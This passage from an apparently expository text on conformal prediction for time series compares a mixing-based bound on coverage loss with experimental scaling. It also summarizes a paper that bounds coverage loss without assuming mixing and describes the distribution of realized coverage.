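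$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{mixing time}}{n}}.$$

In its own experiments, the loss instead seemed proportional to the mixing time divided by $n$. For a mixing time of 10 steps and 1,000 calibration points, ignoring constants, the older theory gives a loss of 10 percentage points, while the experimental pattern gives 1. The older theory correctly predicts that the loss disappears with more data, but it is too pessimistic to explain how well sample splitting does on moderately dependent series.

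Mixing is also hard to check, and it fails for some simple series whose dependence fades quickly. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, bound the loss of coverage without assuming mixing. They also study realized coverage, the share of outcomes in a test period that the prediction sets contain. With dependent data, the spread of this share can differ from the one given in the previous section for independent data, and a user needs to know it to tell a failing method from bad luck. The paper proves that realized coverage is approximately normal for long series if the dependence is not too strong. If the dependence fades very slowly, the limit need not be normal, and the paper estimates the spread from blocks of consecutive observations instead.
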